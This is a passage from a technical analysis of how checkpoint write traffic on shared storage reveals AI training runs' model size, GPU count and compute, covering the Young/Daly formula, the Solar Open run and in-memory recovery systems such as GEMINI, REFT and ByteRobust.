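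Larger clusters tended to save more often, as the theory predicts, but the correlation between cluster size and save interval was weak (−0.13). This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because Lockwood used the number of GPUs in the whole cluster, so a job that used a tenth of a large cluster would have counted as a large one. The survey also left out clusters with 1,024 GPUs or fewer, which narrows the range of sizes. Still, an observer of shared storage often knows only the size of the cluster too, and such an observer can infer almost nothing about the number of GPUs from the interval.

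Larger models tended to have longer intervals between saves, with a correlation of 0.27. The Young/Daly formula gives a longer interval when each save holds up training for longer, as might happen with larger checkpoints. But larger models also tend to run on more GPUs, which should shorten the interval. Developers may simply want to store fewer checkpoints when each one is very large.

Training software makes it easy to choose an interval without considering failures. It usually counts the interval in steps, not minutes. A guide to torchtitan, a widely available training program, uses 500 steps in its example, and AMD's *Checkpoint management* gives 500 as the default for AMD's version of torchtitan. NVIDIA's training software also sets the interval in steps. Developers who keep the same setting on a faster cluster will have fewer minutes between saves, whether or not the cluster fails more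 often.

### Why asynchronous saving breaks the link

In the Young/Daly formula, δ is the time the GPUs wait during a save. An observer can estimate δ from the length of the burst when saving is synchronous, but not when it is asynchronous, because training then continues during the write. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) counts only the time that a save blocks training as overhead.

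A save can take much longer than the GPUs wait for it. In PyTorch's test with a 405-billion-parameter model, the GPUs waited 1.5 seconds, while the whole save took about 135 seconds. On a cluster that failed every 3.1 hours, the formula would give 3 minutes between saves based on the waiting time and 29 minutes based on the whole save. An observer who mistook the length of the burst for the waiting time would expect saves about ten times too far apart.

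Tiered saving weakens the link further, because a run can recover from most failures with its local copies. Lockwood notes that these copies usually survive because most failures affect a single GPU or network link, and cites Meta's finding that only 5% of failures took down a whole server. The copy on shared storage is therefore needed for only about one failure in 20. The mean time between those failures is 20 times as long, so the best interval between drains is √20, or about 4.5, times as long if each drain takes the same amount of time away from training. *Leto* similarly counts only the failures that require a checkpoint when a system can recover from some failures without one.

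But a drain barely interrupts the GPUs, so δ is close to zero, and the interval the formula recommends shrinks towards zero with it. A run can't start draining a new checkpoint every few seconds when each drain takes minutes. The interval must therefore depend on something else, such as the speed of the storage, the space available for old checkpoints or how often the developers want to test the model.

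In October 2025, Lockwood still wrote that the interval between saves should depend on how often a job crashes, and suggested one-tenth of the time between failures as reasonable. According to the 2026 talk, the interval is probably related to failures, but not by the Young/Daly formula, because saving is asynchronous. The talk also shows that cluster size explains little about the interval.

### The Solar Open run

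The most detailed public record of one run's save intervals comes from Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model that Upstage trained in 2025. The training ran on 60 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, plus three spare servers. Lablup searched 55 days of records for times when the servers' combined write rate exceeded 20 gigabytes per second, and found 523 saves.

The intervals fell into three groups. They matched three phases of training in which Upstage gave the model increasingly long pieces of text, known as sequences:

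| Sequence length | Saves | Median interval | Estimated save time | Young/Daly interval | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 466 | 133.5 min | 18 s | 44.9 min | 2.20% |
| 32,000 tokens | 36 | 199 min | 31.7 s | 59.7 min | 3.22% |
| 100,000 tokens | 21 | 81.5 min | 30 s | 58.1 min | 1.82% |

To find the mean time between failures, Lablup divided 1,294 hours of training by 23 abnormal terminations, which gives 56.2 hours. For the first phase, the best interval is then:

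T = √(2 × 18 s × 56.2 h) = √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 s ≈ 45 minutes

This result is approximate. The monitoring system took one reading every 30 seconds, so Lablup estimated the 18 seconds from how many consecutive readings each burst covered. Lablup also assumed that the GPUs waited for as long as each burst lasted. They did slow down briefly at each save. With only 23 terminations, random variation alone means the true optimum could be anywhere from about 37 to 57 minutes. Some of the 23 were deliberate stops by operators, and leaving them out would lengthen the optimal interval.

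None of this comes close to explaining 133.5 minutes. Including the time to restart makes little difference, since a formula in *SPARe* that does so gives 45.5 minutes. Upstage was saving about a third as often as the theory recommends, but lost little extra time as a result. The waste at the optimum would have been about 1.3%, so better timing would have avoided roughly nine hours of waste over the whole first phase.

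Upstage's run used 480 GPUs throughout. An observer who assumed that Upstage followed the formula would have estimated about 55, 43 and 240 GPUs from the three intervals, even with the correct save times and this cluster's own failure rate.

### What changes in the interval reveal

The shifts in the interval between saves, from 133.5 to 199 and then 81.5 minutes, show that something about the run changed. In the first phase, the intervals had a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes, so a lasting jump of more than an hour stands out after a few saves. The amount written per save stayed the same, which suggests that the developers had not switched models. Lablup knew from *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) that the sequences had become longer, but from the storage records alone, the cause could equally have been a new setting, a software update or a change in the number of GPUs.

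An observer might also hope to work out how long each training step took. However, the interval is the product of two unknowns:

save interval = steps per save × time per step

For the first phase, Upstage published enough to separate them. Each step processed about 55 million tokens, and training reached 7,200 tokens per second. This must be the speed of each GPU, because the whole cluster would have needed almost 90 years to train the model at that rate. With 480 GPUs, a step took about 16 seconds, so 133.5 minutes is almost exactly 500 steps. Upstage used torchtitan, whose example also has 500 steps between saves, so 500 is very likely the actual setting.

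If Upstage still saved every 500 steps in the second phase, each step took about 24 seconds. That is plausible, since longer sequences need more computation per token, and Lablup attributes the longer interval to slower steps. In the third phase, however, each step would have taken just under 10 seconds, and the GPUs would have been processing tokens faster than in the first phase, despite sequences 25 times as long. Upstage therefore probably reduced the number of steps between saves. The interval fits both 200 steps of about 24 seconds and 100 steps of about 49 seconds.

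Storage records give a better idea of how long a run lasted, provided they cover all of it. Multiplying the number of saves in each phase by that phase's median interval gives about 49 of the 55 days, and interruptions probably account for much of the rest. But 466 saves at 500-step intervals would cover only about 12.8 trillion tokens, and Upstage had prepared 19.7 trillion for pretraining. The records therefore probably begin well into the run, and an observer who took the first recorded save as the start would have underestimated the run's length.

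### What restarts reveal

A crash during Solar Open's training would not have shown up immediately in its storage traffic. Each server kept its training data in memory, so the cluster read almost nothing from shared storage between saves. An observer would have noticed the crash only when the next save didn't appear, unless the records also showed the servers disconnecting.

The restart is much easier to see because it begins with a burst of reads. Loading took a median of 31 minutes across the 20 sessions that Lablup could measure. The next save came a full interval after training resumed. The time from the last save to the burst of reads includes both lost training and idle time, and an observer can't separate the two from storage records alone. Lablup could separate them because it had the training software's logs. Each abnormal termination lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close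 to the 1.1 hours expected if failures occur at random within a 133.5-minute save interval.

The timing of repeated restarts can also show whether software or people restarted the run. The cluster's automatic system retried a median of 11 minutes after a session ended, and half of the gaps were between 10 and 11 minutes. Manual restarts came anywhere from 0 to 430 minutes later. A series of failed automatic retries could therefore produce bursts of traffic about as regular as the saves in Lockwood's survey, if the attempts got far enough to load the checkpoint, but these bursts would be reads rather than writes.

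Counting restarts gives an observer a more direct estimate of the mean time between failures than the save interval does, because the count doesn't depend on how the developer chose to save. Solar Open failed once every 56.2 hours, which would suggest about 900 GPUs at Llama 3's failure rate. This is nearly twice the true number, because Solar Open had one abnormal termination per 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 51,000 for Llama 3. The estimate is still much closer than the 55 GPUs suggested by the save interval in the first phase, but it required 55 days of records and 23 interruptions.

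## Estimating a model's size from its checkpoint writes

The number of bytes in a save is a much better guide to the model than the time between saves. Dividing it by the number of bytes that each parameter adds to a checkpoint gives the total number of parameters:

parameters = bytes per save / bytes per parameter

An observer can measure the size of a checkpoint's write burst but has to assume the number of bytes saved per parameter, usually 14. On that assumption, a 14-terabyte burst comes from a model with a trillion parameters. For Upstage's Solar Open, whose size and write traffic are both public, this method underestimates the parameter count by 10 to 14%.

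### From write records to a parameter count

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Isolate the bursts and subtract the write traffic that continues between them.
2. Add up each burst over all the servers.
3. Group bursts of similar size.
4. Work out which group contains full checkpoints and which contains weights-only saves.
5. Divide the typical size of a full checkpoint by the assumed number of bytes per parameter.

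An observer who doesn't subtract the other traffic can greatly overestimate the model's size. For ByteDance's large text-only run, counting the logits it could write during a save would have nearly doubled the estimate.

The number of bytes written should also come from a running counter, not from multiplying a write rate by a duration. Lablup reports an average rate of 40.1 gigabytes per second during Solar Open's saves and an estimated save time of 18 seconds in the first phase. Their product is about 720 gigabytes, little more than half of what the servers wrote. The monitoring system averaged the rate over 30 seconds, so the average for a shorter burst included idle time.

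The second step is necessary because one server's share can be about the same for a small model as for a large one. In the MLPerf Storage benchmark, eight processes (about one server's worth) write 105 gigabytes for the model with 8 billion parameters and 94 gigabytes for the one with 405 billion, according to MLCommons. The larger model's checkpoint is split across more servers.

Servers in the same run can also write very different amounts. For each Solar Open checkpoint, 48 servers wrote about 26 gigabytes each and the other 12 wrote about 2 each. At 14 bytes per parameter, an observer who measured one server and multiplied by 60 would have estimated 111 billion parameters or fewer than 9 billion, depending on the server. *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP*, by Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues, describes an older method in which one process collects and writes the whole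 checkpoint. Adding up the writes from all the servers gives the right total in both cases.

For the third step, Lockwood groups a run's checkpoints by statistical clustering and takes the centre of the cluster as their size. This keeps unusual bursts, such as a save cut short by a crash, from distorting the result, and separates full checkpoints from weights-only saves. If a 405-billion-parameter run alternated between full checkpoints of 5.67 terabytes and weights-only saves of 0.81 terabytes, the average burst of 3.24 terabytes would give an estimate of only 231 billion parameters.

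An observer who sees both a full checkpoint and a save of the weights alone may be able to check the assumed 14 bytes per parameter. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022, reports 2.3 terabytes for a full checkpoint and 329 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights alone. The full checkpoint is about seven times as large, and each weight takes 2 bytes, so the full checkpoint holds about 14 bytes per parameter.

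This check fails if the observer is wrong about the number format of the weights. By default, AMD's version of torchtitan saves only the weights at the end of a run, as 32-bit numbers that take 4 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint with 12 bytes per parameter would be three times as large. But a run that stored its weights and both moments in 16 bits would also have a ratio of three, with 6 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint and 2 in a weights-only save. For a burst of the same size, the 16-bit model would have twice as many parameters. NVIDIA's *Mixed-Precision Training* describes this all-16-bit approach as common in examples of fine-tuning but advises against it for pretraining, because rounding can erase small changes to the moments.

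### Testing the method on Solar Open

Solar Open has 102.6 billion parameters in total. Lablup reports that each server wrote 20.55 gigabytes per save and the whole cluster wrote 1,295 gigabytes. That total is 63 × 20.55, which includes the cluster's three spare servers. A run on 60 servers would write 60 × 20.55, or 1,233 gigabytes.

There are two likely explanations. Lablup may have measured the average for the 60 training servers and multiplied it by 63 by mistake, which would make the true total 1,233 gigabytes. Or it may have measured a total of 1,295 gigabytes and divided it by all 63 servers, which would make the true average 21.6 gigabytes per training server. The rounded figures for the two groups of servers add up to 1,272 gigabytes, about midway between the two totals, so they don't show which explanation is right.

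| Total per save | Estimate at 14 bytes | Error | Actual bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,233 GB | 88 billion | −14% | 12.0 |
| 1,295 GB | 92.5 billion | −10% | 12.6 |

The estimate is too low because Solar Open's checkpoints contained fewer than 14 bytes per parameter. Upstage trained the model using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and torchtitan, which keeps the weights in 32 bits by default. As NVIDIA explains for a similar set-up, a 32-bit weight serves as its own master copy, so there is no separate 16-bit weight to save. Each parameter therefore takes up 4 bytes for the weight and 4 for each of the two moments, or 12 in all. The GPUs did most of their arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but this doesn't affect the size of the saved state.

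At exactly 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint would be 1,231 gigabytes, which makes the lower total of 1,233 gigabytes more likely. The match is not independent proof of the 12-byte recipe, because the recipe is the main reason for preferring that total.

Units are another possible source of error. Lablup correctly converts the storage system's capacity of 2 pebibytes to about 2,252 decimal terabytes, so its gigabytes are probably decimal too. If they were gibibytes, the two totals would come to 12.9 and 13.6 bytes per parameter, much closer to the usual assumption of 14.

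In other respects, this was an easy test. Jobs on 60 servers occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time, so there was little other traffic to confuse with the saves. The training servers sent the same amount of data as the storage system received, so the count did not include extra copies that the storage system made internally. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the assumed bytes per parameter.

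### What VAST's ±15% covers

Lockwood gives an uncertainty of about ±15% for the model sizes in VAST's 2025 survey and describes it as systematic. A systematic error affects every save in the same way, so measuring more saves doesn't reduce it. Solar Open's servers wrote almost the same amount at each of 523 saves, so an observer who assumed 14 bytes per parameter would have made nearly the same error each time.

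Solar Open, which has 102.6 billion parameters, falls near the edge of this range. If the total was 1,233 gigabytes, the estimated range is 75 to 101 billion parameters, just below the true size; if it was 1,295 gigabytes, the range is 79 to 106 billion, which includes it. This run tests the estimate on data outside the original analysis, since its cluster had only 504 GPUs, too few for either of Lockwood's surveys.

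BLOOM fits the assumption of 14 bytes per parameter much better. The checkpoint in BigScience's online repository *bloom-optimizer-states* takes up 2.51 terabytes, which suggests 179 billion parameters, about 2% too many. BigScience's figure of 2.3 terabytes would give 164 billion, or 7% too few. The two sizes probably describe the same amount of data in different units, since 2.3 tebibytes is 2.53 terabytes. Confusing terabytes with tebibytes causes an error of up to 10%.

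An uncertainty of 15% in model size corresponds to a range of about 12.2 to 16.5 bytes per parameter. That range covers the usual recipe and Lockwood's older rule of thumb of 16 bytes, but not quite the 12 bytes that Solar Open probably used. It certainly doesn't cover a run that uses Muon or stores its moments at low precision.

The 12-byte recipe may be common in newer software. NVIDIA recommends two setups for long training runs, and both keep about 12 bytes of weights and optimizer state per parameter in memory. One is the recipe with 32-bit weights, and the other splits each master weight into a 16-bit weight and a 16-bit remainder, which together take the same space as one 32-bit number. If the 800-billion-parameter run in VAST's records also saved 12 bytes per parameter, the model actually had about 933 billion parameters, slightly above the top of Lockwood's range.

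### Why growth in used space is a weaker measure

An observer without write counters could instead estimate the model's size from the growth in used storage space. Solar Open's storage filled from about 450 to 963 terabytes during the 55 days of records, an increase that Lablup rounds to 510 terabytes. Dividing this by 523 saves gives 975 gigabytes per save, or 70 billion parameters at 14 bytes each, which is 32% too low. Using the correct 12 bytes gives 81 billion, which is still too low.

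At 1,233 gigabytes per save, the run wrote about 645 terabytes of checkpoints, so roughly a fifth of that volume isn't reflected in the growth in storage use. Deleted files or compression inside the storage system could account for the difference. Growth can also overstate the checkpoint volume, because datasets, logs and other people's files fill the same space.

Deleting old checkpoints can make growth in used storage useless for estimating a model's size. Under AMD's default settings, which keep only the latest ten checkpoints, used storage would stop growing after the tenth save. Solar Open's storage grew by the equivalent of more than 400 full checkpoints, so Upstage evidently kept most of them.

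The jump in used space at a single save is more informative than the average over weeks, if the records are frequent enough and the storage doesn't free old space at the same time. On Solar Open's cluster, the operators set the storage to delete files in the background, so a file could keep taking up space for some time after the software deleted it.

### An error budget

For a burst of 14 terabytes, the choice of recipe alone changes the estimate by a factor of two:

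| Assumed bytes per parameter | Estimated parameters | Compared with 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 trillion | +75% |
| 10 | 1.40 trillion | +40% |
| 12 | 1.17 trillion | +17% |
| 14 | 1.00 trillion | — |
| 16 | 0.875 trillion | −12.5% |

An observer who always assumes the usual 14 bytes per parameter is more likely to badly underestimate a model's size than to badly overestimate it, because recipes that save fewer bytes differ more from 14 than recipes that save extra. The all-16-bit recipe would give 2.33 trillion parameters, but few developers would risk it for a pretraining run of this size.

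Miscounting the bytes adds further errors. The next table uses a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and a full checkpoint of 14 terabytes. The 25% compression is an arbitrary example.

| What goes wrong | Bytes counted | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The observer reads tebibytes as terabytes | 12.7 TB | 0.91 trillion |
| The developer compresses checkpoints by 25% before writing | 10.5 TB | 0.75 trillion |
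| Each save contains only a third of the state | 4.7 TB | 0.33 trillion |
| The observer mistakes a 16-bit weights-only save for a full checkpoint | 2 TB | 0.14 trillion |
| Two identical runs save at the same time | 28 TB | 2 trillion |
| The counter includes three copies made inside the storage system | 42 TB | 3 trillion |

These errors multiply with the error from the recipe:

estimate / true size = (bytes counted / bytes in the checkpoint) × (true bytes per parameter / assumed bytes per parameter)

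Suppose a developer trains with Muon, which takes 10 bytes per parameter, and compresses the checkpoint by a fifth. Each parameter then adds 8 bytes to the writes, and an observer who assumes 14 would estimate the model at 57% of its real size. Errors can also cancel. If a run saves 12 bytes per parameter and the observer overcounts the volume by a sixth, assuming 14 bytes gives exactly the right size.

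An observer can avoid some of these errors more easily than others. A storage operator knows how many copies its system makes. It can also use the volume that arrives from the servers instead of the volume that reaches the drives, which avoids errors from both copying and compression inside the storage system. Compression on the training servers still reduces the incoming volume, and if it shrinks every checkpoint by about the same amount, the operator can't detect it from the regular bursts.

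Partial saves make the estimate too low, sometimes slightly and sometimes drastically. An adapter checkpoint is often only a few megabytes, according to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, and a 7-megabyte save would give an estimate of half a million parameters. The estimate is too high when data-parallel replicas save duplicates. Solar Open trained on six replicas, and if each had saved its own copy, every save would have totaled 7.4 terabytes and given an estimate of 528 billion parameters.

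The grouping step can often still handle two runs that share storage, a case that Lockwood excluded. Suppose each run has the median interval and overlap from the 2026 survey, and so writes for about 65 seconds every 10 minutes. If their timing is unrelated, a burst from one run would touch a burst from the other about 22% of the time. Most bursts would therefore still have the right size, and the merged ones would form a separate, larger group. With five such runs, only about 38% of a run's bursts would not touch a burst from another run, so the observer would need to separate the traffic by customer or server address.

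### Why size does not give the computation

Even a perfect estimate of a model's size leaves out most of what determines how much computation its training takes. A common approximation is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The checkpoint's size depends on the total number of parameters, not on either of the last two quantities. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also notes that it follows total parameters in mixture-of-experts models.

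Solar Open has 12 billion active parameters, according to *Solar Open Technical Report*, and Upstage prepared 19.7 trillion tokens for pretraining. The formula gives about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. Even an observer who knew the number of tokens would estimate 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than eight times as many, if they treated all 102.6 billion parameters as active.

The number of active parameters depends partly on how many experts the router picks for each token, which doesn't affect the checkpoint's size. In each layer of Solar Open, the router picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. If Upstage had set the router to pick 16, the model would have had about 18 billion active parameters and needed roughly 50% more computation per token, but the number of weights to save would have been the same.

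Upstage's next model, Solar Open 2, has 250 billion parameters in total and 15 billion active, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). With the same recipe, its checkpoints would be 2.4 times as large as Solar Open's, but each token would need only about 1.25 times as much computation. Both models have 48 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, so the rule that relates a checkpoint's size to layers and width would wrongly predict checkpoints of the same size. Upstage also initialised the new model partly with weights from the old one, and a checkpoint's size doesn't reflect the computation used to train an earlier model.

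Counting saves isn't enough to work out the number of training tokens either. Solar Open probably trained on about 27.5 billion tokens between saves in its first phase, but calculating that requires knowing that Upstage saved every 500 steps and processed 55 million tokens per step. The batches shrank to 47 million tokens in the second phase and were 49 million in the third, but the saves stayed the same size.

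The uncertainty is large enough that the same burst could come from a training run above or below a legal threshold. Suppose two trillion-parameter models both produce 14-terabyte checkpoints. The first uses every parameter for every token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in the rescinded American order. The second uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, about 55 billion, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one thirty-sixth as many.

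## Recovery from memory instead of storage

An observer can estimate a model's size only from checkpoints that reach shared storage, and a run can recover from most failures without them. When one server breaks, the others still hold nearly all of the run's state. If the broken server had copied its shard to another server's memory, a replacement can fetch that copy, and training continues without reading shared storage. Several systems now make such copies after every training step.

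### GEMINI

Most of them are modeled on GEMINI, a system from Rice University and Amazon Web Services that is unrelated to Google's models of the same name. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) starts from the slowness of remote storage. At 20 gigabits per second, saving one checkpoint of the language model MT-NLG would take 42 minutes. But GPU servers have plenty of main memory. Each server in GEMINI's largest test had 1,152 gigabytes, compared with 320 gigabytes across its eight GPUs.

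GEMINI keeps each server's checkpoint shard in that server's main memory and sends a copy to at least one partner. After a software crash, every server reloads from its own memory. After a hardware failure, the replacement server gets its shard from a partner. If a server and all its partners fail together, the whole run has to go back to an older checkpoint on remote storage, because shards from different steps can't be combined into a consistent checkpoint.

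The choice of partners affects how often that happens. Suppose four servers each keep two copies of their shard, and two servers fail. If the servers form two fixed pairs, two of the six possible combinations destroy both copies of something. If each server instead sends its copy to the next one in a ring, four of the six do. Wang and colleagues therefore use fixed groups, and prove that this is the best arrangement when the groups divide the servers evenly. With N servers, m copies and k simultaneous failures, the chance of losing every copy of some shard is at most:

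N · C(N − m, k − m) / (m · C(N, k))

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two copies and two failures, the formula gives 1/(N − 1), which is 6.7% with 16 servers and 0.1% with 1,000. Three failures among 16 servers would destroy both copies of something 20% of the time. The formula applies only when every combination of failed servers is equally likely, so it doesn't cover a power cut that shuts down neighbouring servers together.

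The copies travel over the network that the GPUs use to exchange data during training, so GEMINI sends them when that network is idle. It runs roughly the first 20 steps without saving and records the idle periods, which hardly change from one step to the next. It then cuts each shard into chunks that fit into those periods. The receiving GPU has little free memory, so GEMINI reserves only 128 megabytes on it, divided into four buffers. While one buffer empties into main memory, another can receive the next chunk. On a 40-billion-parameter model, copying without this scheduling made each step 10.1% longer. Scheduling with a single buffer reduced the delay to 3.5%, and using four buffers almost eliminated it.

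A crash during copying could ruin the new copy, so GEMINI keeps the previous one until the new one is complete. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a similar system in which the server and its partner each alternate between two buffers. The training algorithm changes the weights only after the partner has the full copy.

In their largest real test, Wang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 servers. Each step took 62 seconds and each save less than 3, so GEMINI could save at every step. Fetching a lost shard from a partner also took less than 3 seconds, but the whole recovery took about 7 minutes after a software failure and 12 after a hardware failure. Most of that time was spent converting the saved state into a loadable form, restarting the software and, where necessary, obtaining a new server. In a simulation of 1,000 servers, about 91% of the time was productive. According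 to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, reviewers had access to GEMINI's code and reproduced its results.

### REFT and erasure coding

GEMINI's tests divided the model in a way that gives each GPU a small shard and leaves the network idle for long periods. Many large runs instead combine several ways of dividing the work, which gives each server more to save and keeps the network busier. *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested GEMINI's method in such runs on 8 to 32 AMD GPUs and found that sending the copies took up to 6.63 times as long as a training step.

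The REFT system avoids sending copies between servers by using data each server already has. Data-parallel replicas hold identical weights, so a server can save part of another server's shard from its own GPUs. The simplest version saves a second full shard this way, which doubles the amount each server must save.

Erasure coding makes the extra data smaller. Take four servers, A to D, that divide the saving of the same weights among them. Server A saves its own shard and also combines one piece each from the shards of B, C and D:

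p = b ⊕ c ⊕ d

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The result, p, is only as long as one piece. If B fails, the others can reconstruct its piece as b = p ⊕ c ⊕ d. With four replicas, each server stores extra data a third the size of its own shard.

The optimizer state needs a different method because many runs split it across the replicas without keeping duplicates. A REFT server keeps a copy of another server's part in main memory, saves the gradients for that part from its own GPUs, and repeats the optimizer's calculations on its CPUs. Either method can survive the loss of one server in each group of replicas.

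Saving added very little time to each training step in the largest tests. On 512 GPUs of the American supercomputer Frontier, a 34-billion-parameter model took 6.32 seconds per step when saving second copies of the shards and 6.26 without any saving. In the test of the method for optimizer state, steps took 6.63 seconds with saving and 6.59 without. Loading a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs took less than a second from memory and 9.3 seconds from a network file system.

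Wang and colleagues also calculate how long a run could rely on memory alone. In their model of a 3,072-GPU run, if a 10% chance of losing the copies in memory is acceptable, a run using REFT needs a durable save only once every 16.22 days, compared with every half a day without REFT. The interval depends on assumed failure rates, which they warn may be too low. A two-month run on that schedule would make only three or four durable saves for recovery, giving an observer few bursts to recognise.

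### TierCheck and Leto

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) reduces the amount of data a run copies at each step by saving the gradients instead of the full state. For large arrays, it keeps only about the largest 1% of the values. These small "differential" saves go to the server's own memory and to a neighbouring server's. In most of the tests, it also saves a full checkpoint every 50 steps. To recover, the software loads the last full checkpoint and applies the saved gradients to it in order.

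The recovered state is close but not identical to the lost one, because most of the gradient values are missing. Han and colleagues checked the effect on accuracy only with a 124-million-parameter model, whose training error stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run. Their speed tests used models of up to 40 billion parameters on 16 GPUs. Saving at every step slowed training of the largest models by 10.7 to 15.1%. For two 20-billion-parameter models, recovery took about 9 seconds after a software failure, 18 after the loss of one server and 25 after the loss of all four.

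In the same test, GEMINI took about 34 seconds, but that comparison is weak because Han and colleagues thought GEMINI's code was not public and tested their own version instead. Their version copied its data to the shared file system after a failure, and so lost the main advantage of keeping the data in memory.

*Leto*, from October 2026, deals with failures that stop the training software but leave the GPUs usable. Normally, a GPU's memory is released when the process using it crashes. Leto gives ownership of that memory to a separate process, so the weights and optimizer state stay in place. A standby process on the same server, already connected to the other servers, then takes over. If a memory fault has damaged part of the state, Leto reconstructs that part from parity data in main memory. Leto also updates the weights in chunks, so a crash halfway through an update doesn't leave an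 unusable mixture of old and new values.

Leto's developers tested it on up to 72 GPUs and caused a failure every 10 minutes. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing system in each comparison. On 64 GPUs, an improved version of GEMINI needed 88 seconds to recover, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work, which Leto largely avoids. The claim of over 95% productive time on 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation. Leto can't help when someone has to repair or replace the hardware, so it relies on an ordinary checkpointing system in those cases.

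Other designs recover from common failures without a saved copy. Han and colleagues list FT-HSDP, Meta's system for training on 100,000 GPUs, which drops the data-parallel replica that contains the failure while the others continue. It goes back to remote storage only after wider failures, which is very disruptive. Gensyn's *CheckFree* describes a method that fills in lost layers using the weights of neighbouring ones, so the run resumes from an approximation of the state it lost.

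### ByteDance's production system

ByteDance has used copies in memory for much larger runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ByteRobust, which had by then been in production for more than a year. After every step, each server saves its shard in its own memory and in a partner's, with the servers' solid-state drives as a second level. In a test with a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary synchronous save. A three-month production run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

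ByteDance's ByteRobust also chooses partners differently from GEMINI. When a run hangs and the engineers can't tell which server is at fault, they remove a group of servers that work closely together. In a 9,600-GPU job, such a group might have eight servers, of which only one or two are usually faulty. If partners were in the same group, removing it would destroy both copies, so ByteRobust picks a partner from outside the group whenever the run's layout allows it.

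*MegaScale* (2024) describes an earlier ByteDance system that copied every checkpoint from main memory to HDFS. Wan and colleagues now want jobs to recover without reading from HDFS, partly because reads are slow and partly because HDFS also fails. HDFS errors caused 1,104 of about 55,000 incidents across ByteDance's training jobs over three months.

### How rarely a run needs the durable copy

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the usual source for how often large runs fail and why. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Han and colleagues attribute 58.7% of these to GPUs and count 466 interruptions in all. Wan and colleagues quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, not just the unexpected ones.

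Lockwood cites a figure from Meta that 5% of failures took down a whole server, which would be about 21 of the 419. The other 95% could not necessarily be repaired from a server's own memory, because operators often remove a server that is still running. Han and colleagues count a broken GPU as a server failure for this reason. In ByteDance's three-month run, engineers or software handled 143 of 175 incidents by removing at least one server and restarting.

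A partner's copy covers those cases as well. As a rough check, suppose that each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected failures had destroyed the copies on one server, and that restoring them took 12 minutes, as in GEMINI's tests. The run had 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. If failures were independent, the chance that a failed server's partner also failed before the copies were restored would be about 1.3% over the 54 days, so the run would probably never have needed shared storage to recover.

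Servers in the same rack can fail together because they share power, cooling and a network switch. TierCheck puts both memory copies in one rack to shorten the distance the traffic travels. Han and colleagues call rack failures exceedingly rare, and rely on shared storage when one happens. How much a run needs a durable copy therefore depends on how often this shared equipment fails, which the Llama 3 percentages don't show.

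### What still reaches shared storage

| System | What it keeps for quick recovery | Largest real test or use | What still reaches shared storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Full state in two servers' memory, every step | 128 GPUs | A full checkpoint every three hours |
| REFT | Full state in memory, with second copies or parity | 512 GPUs | Full checkpoints at a lower frequency, with no fixed interval |
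| TierCheck | Compressed gradients every step, full state every 50 steps | 16 GPUs | Both, with the gradients in batches of five steps |
| Leto | The working state itself, on the same GPUs | 72 GPUs | Whatever the separate checkpointing system writes |
| ByteRobust | Full state on two servers, every step | 9,600 GPUs in production, 16,384 in tests | No stated interval; other ByteDance records show a full checkpoint every 200 or 500 steps |

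A run that can recover from memory may still write to storage as often as one that can't. GEMINI saves to memory at every step, but it also saves to storage every three hours, the same interval BigScience used for BLOOM without in-memory recovery. GEMINI did reduce storage traffic by a factor of 19 compared with saving as fast as the test's storage could manage, about every nine minutes.

TierCheck would make a run more visible. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the shared storage held 228 gibibytes after each clean-up and 342 just before the next full save, so 50 steps of compressed gradients seem to add about half as much data as a full checkpoint. An observer would see a large write every 50 steps, ten times as often as under Solar Open's probable setting, with small writes in between. TierCheck also deletes old saves, so the used space would not keep growing.

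The ByteDance records are stronger evidence because they come from production. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still found these full saves going to HDFS about every half-hour, after ByteRobust had made copies at every step available for recovery. The two accounts may cover different runs, but a company that can recover from memory evidently has other reasons to keep writing to shared storage.

### Why developers keep making durable saves

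One reason is that memory holds very little history. GEMINI keeps two copies of one finished checkpoint and leaves room for two copies of the next. In its 100-billion-parameter test, that would take about 4.8 of the cluster's 18.4 terabytes of main memory, and the oldest state available would be only a step or two behind the current one. Developers who want to undo hundreds of steps of bad training need an older checkpoint.

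People also interrupt runs on purpose. Manual restarts to change code or data made up 17.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted. Engineers sometimes go back several steps to check that the new code gives the same results as the old. ByteRobust can usually change the code without giving up the servers, so the contents of their memory are kept. A run that moves to another cluster, or gives up its servers to a more urgent job, loses everything in memory unless it first saves a copy elsewhere. Some runs also add servers for later stages that train on longer texts, and these servers need their share of the state.

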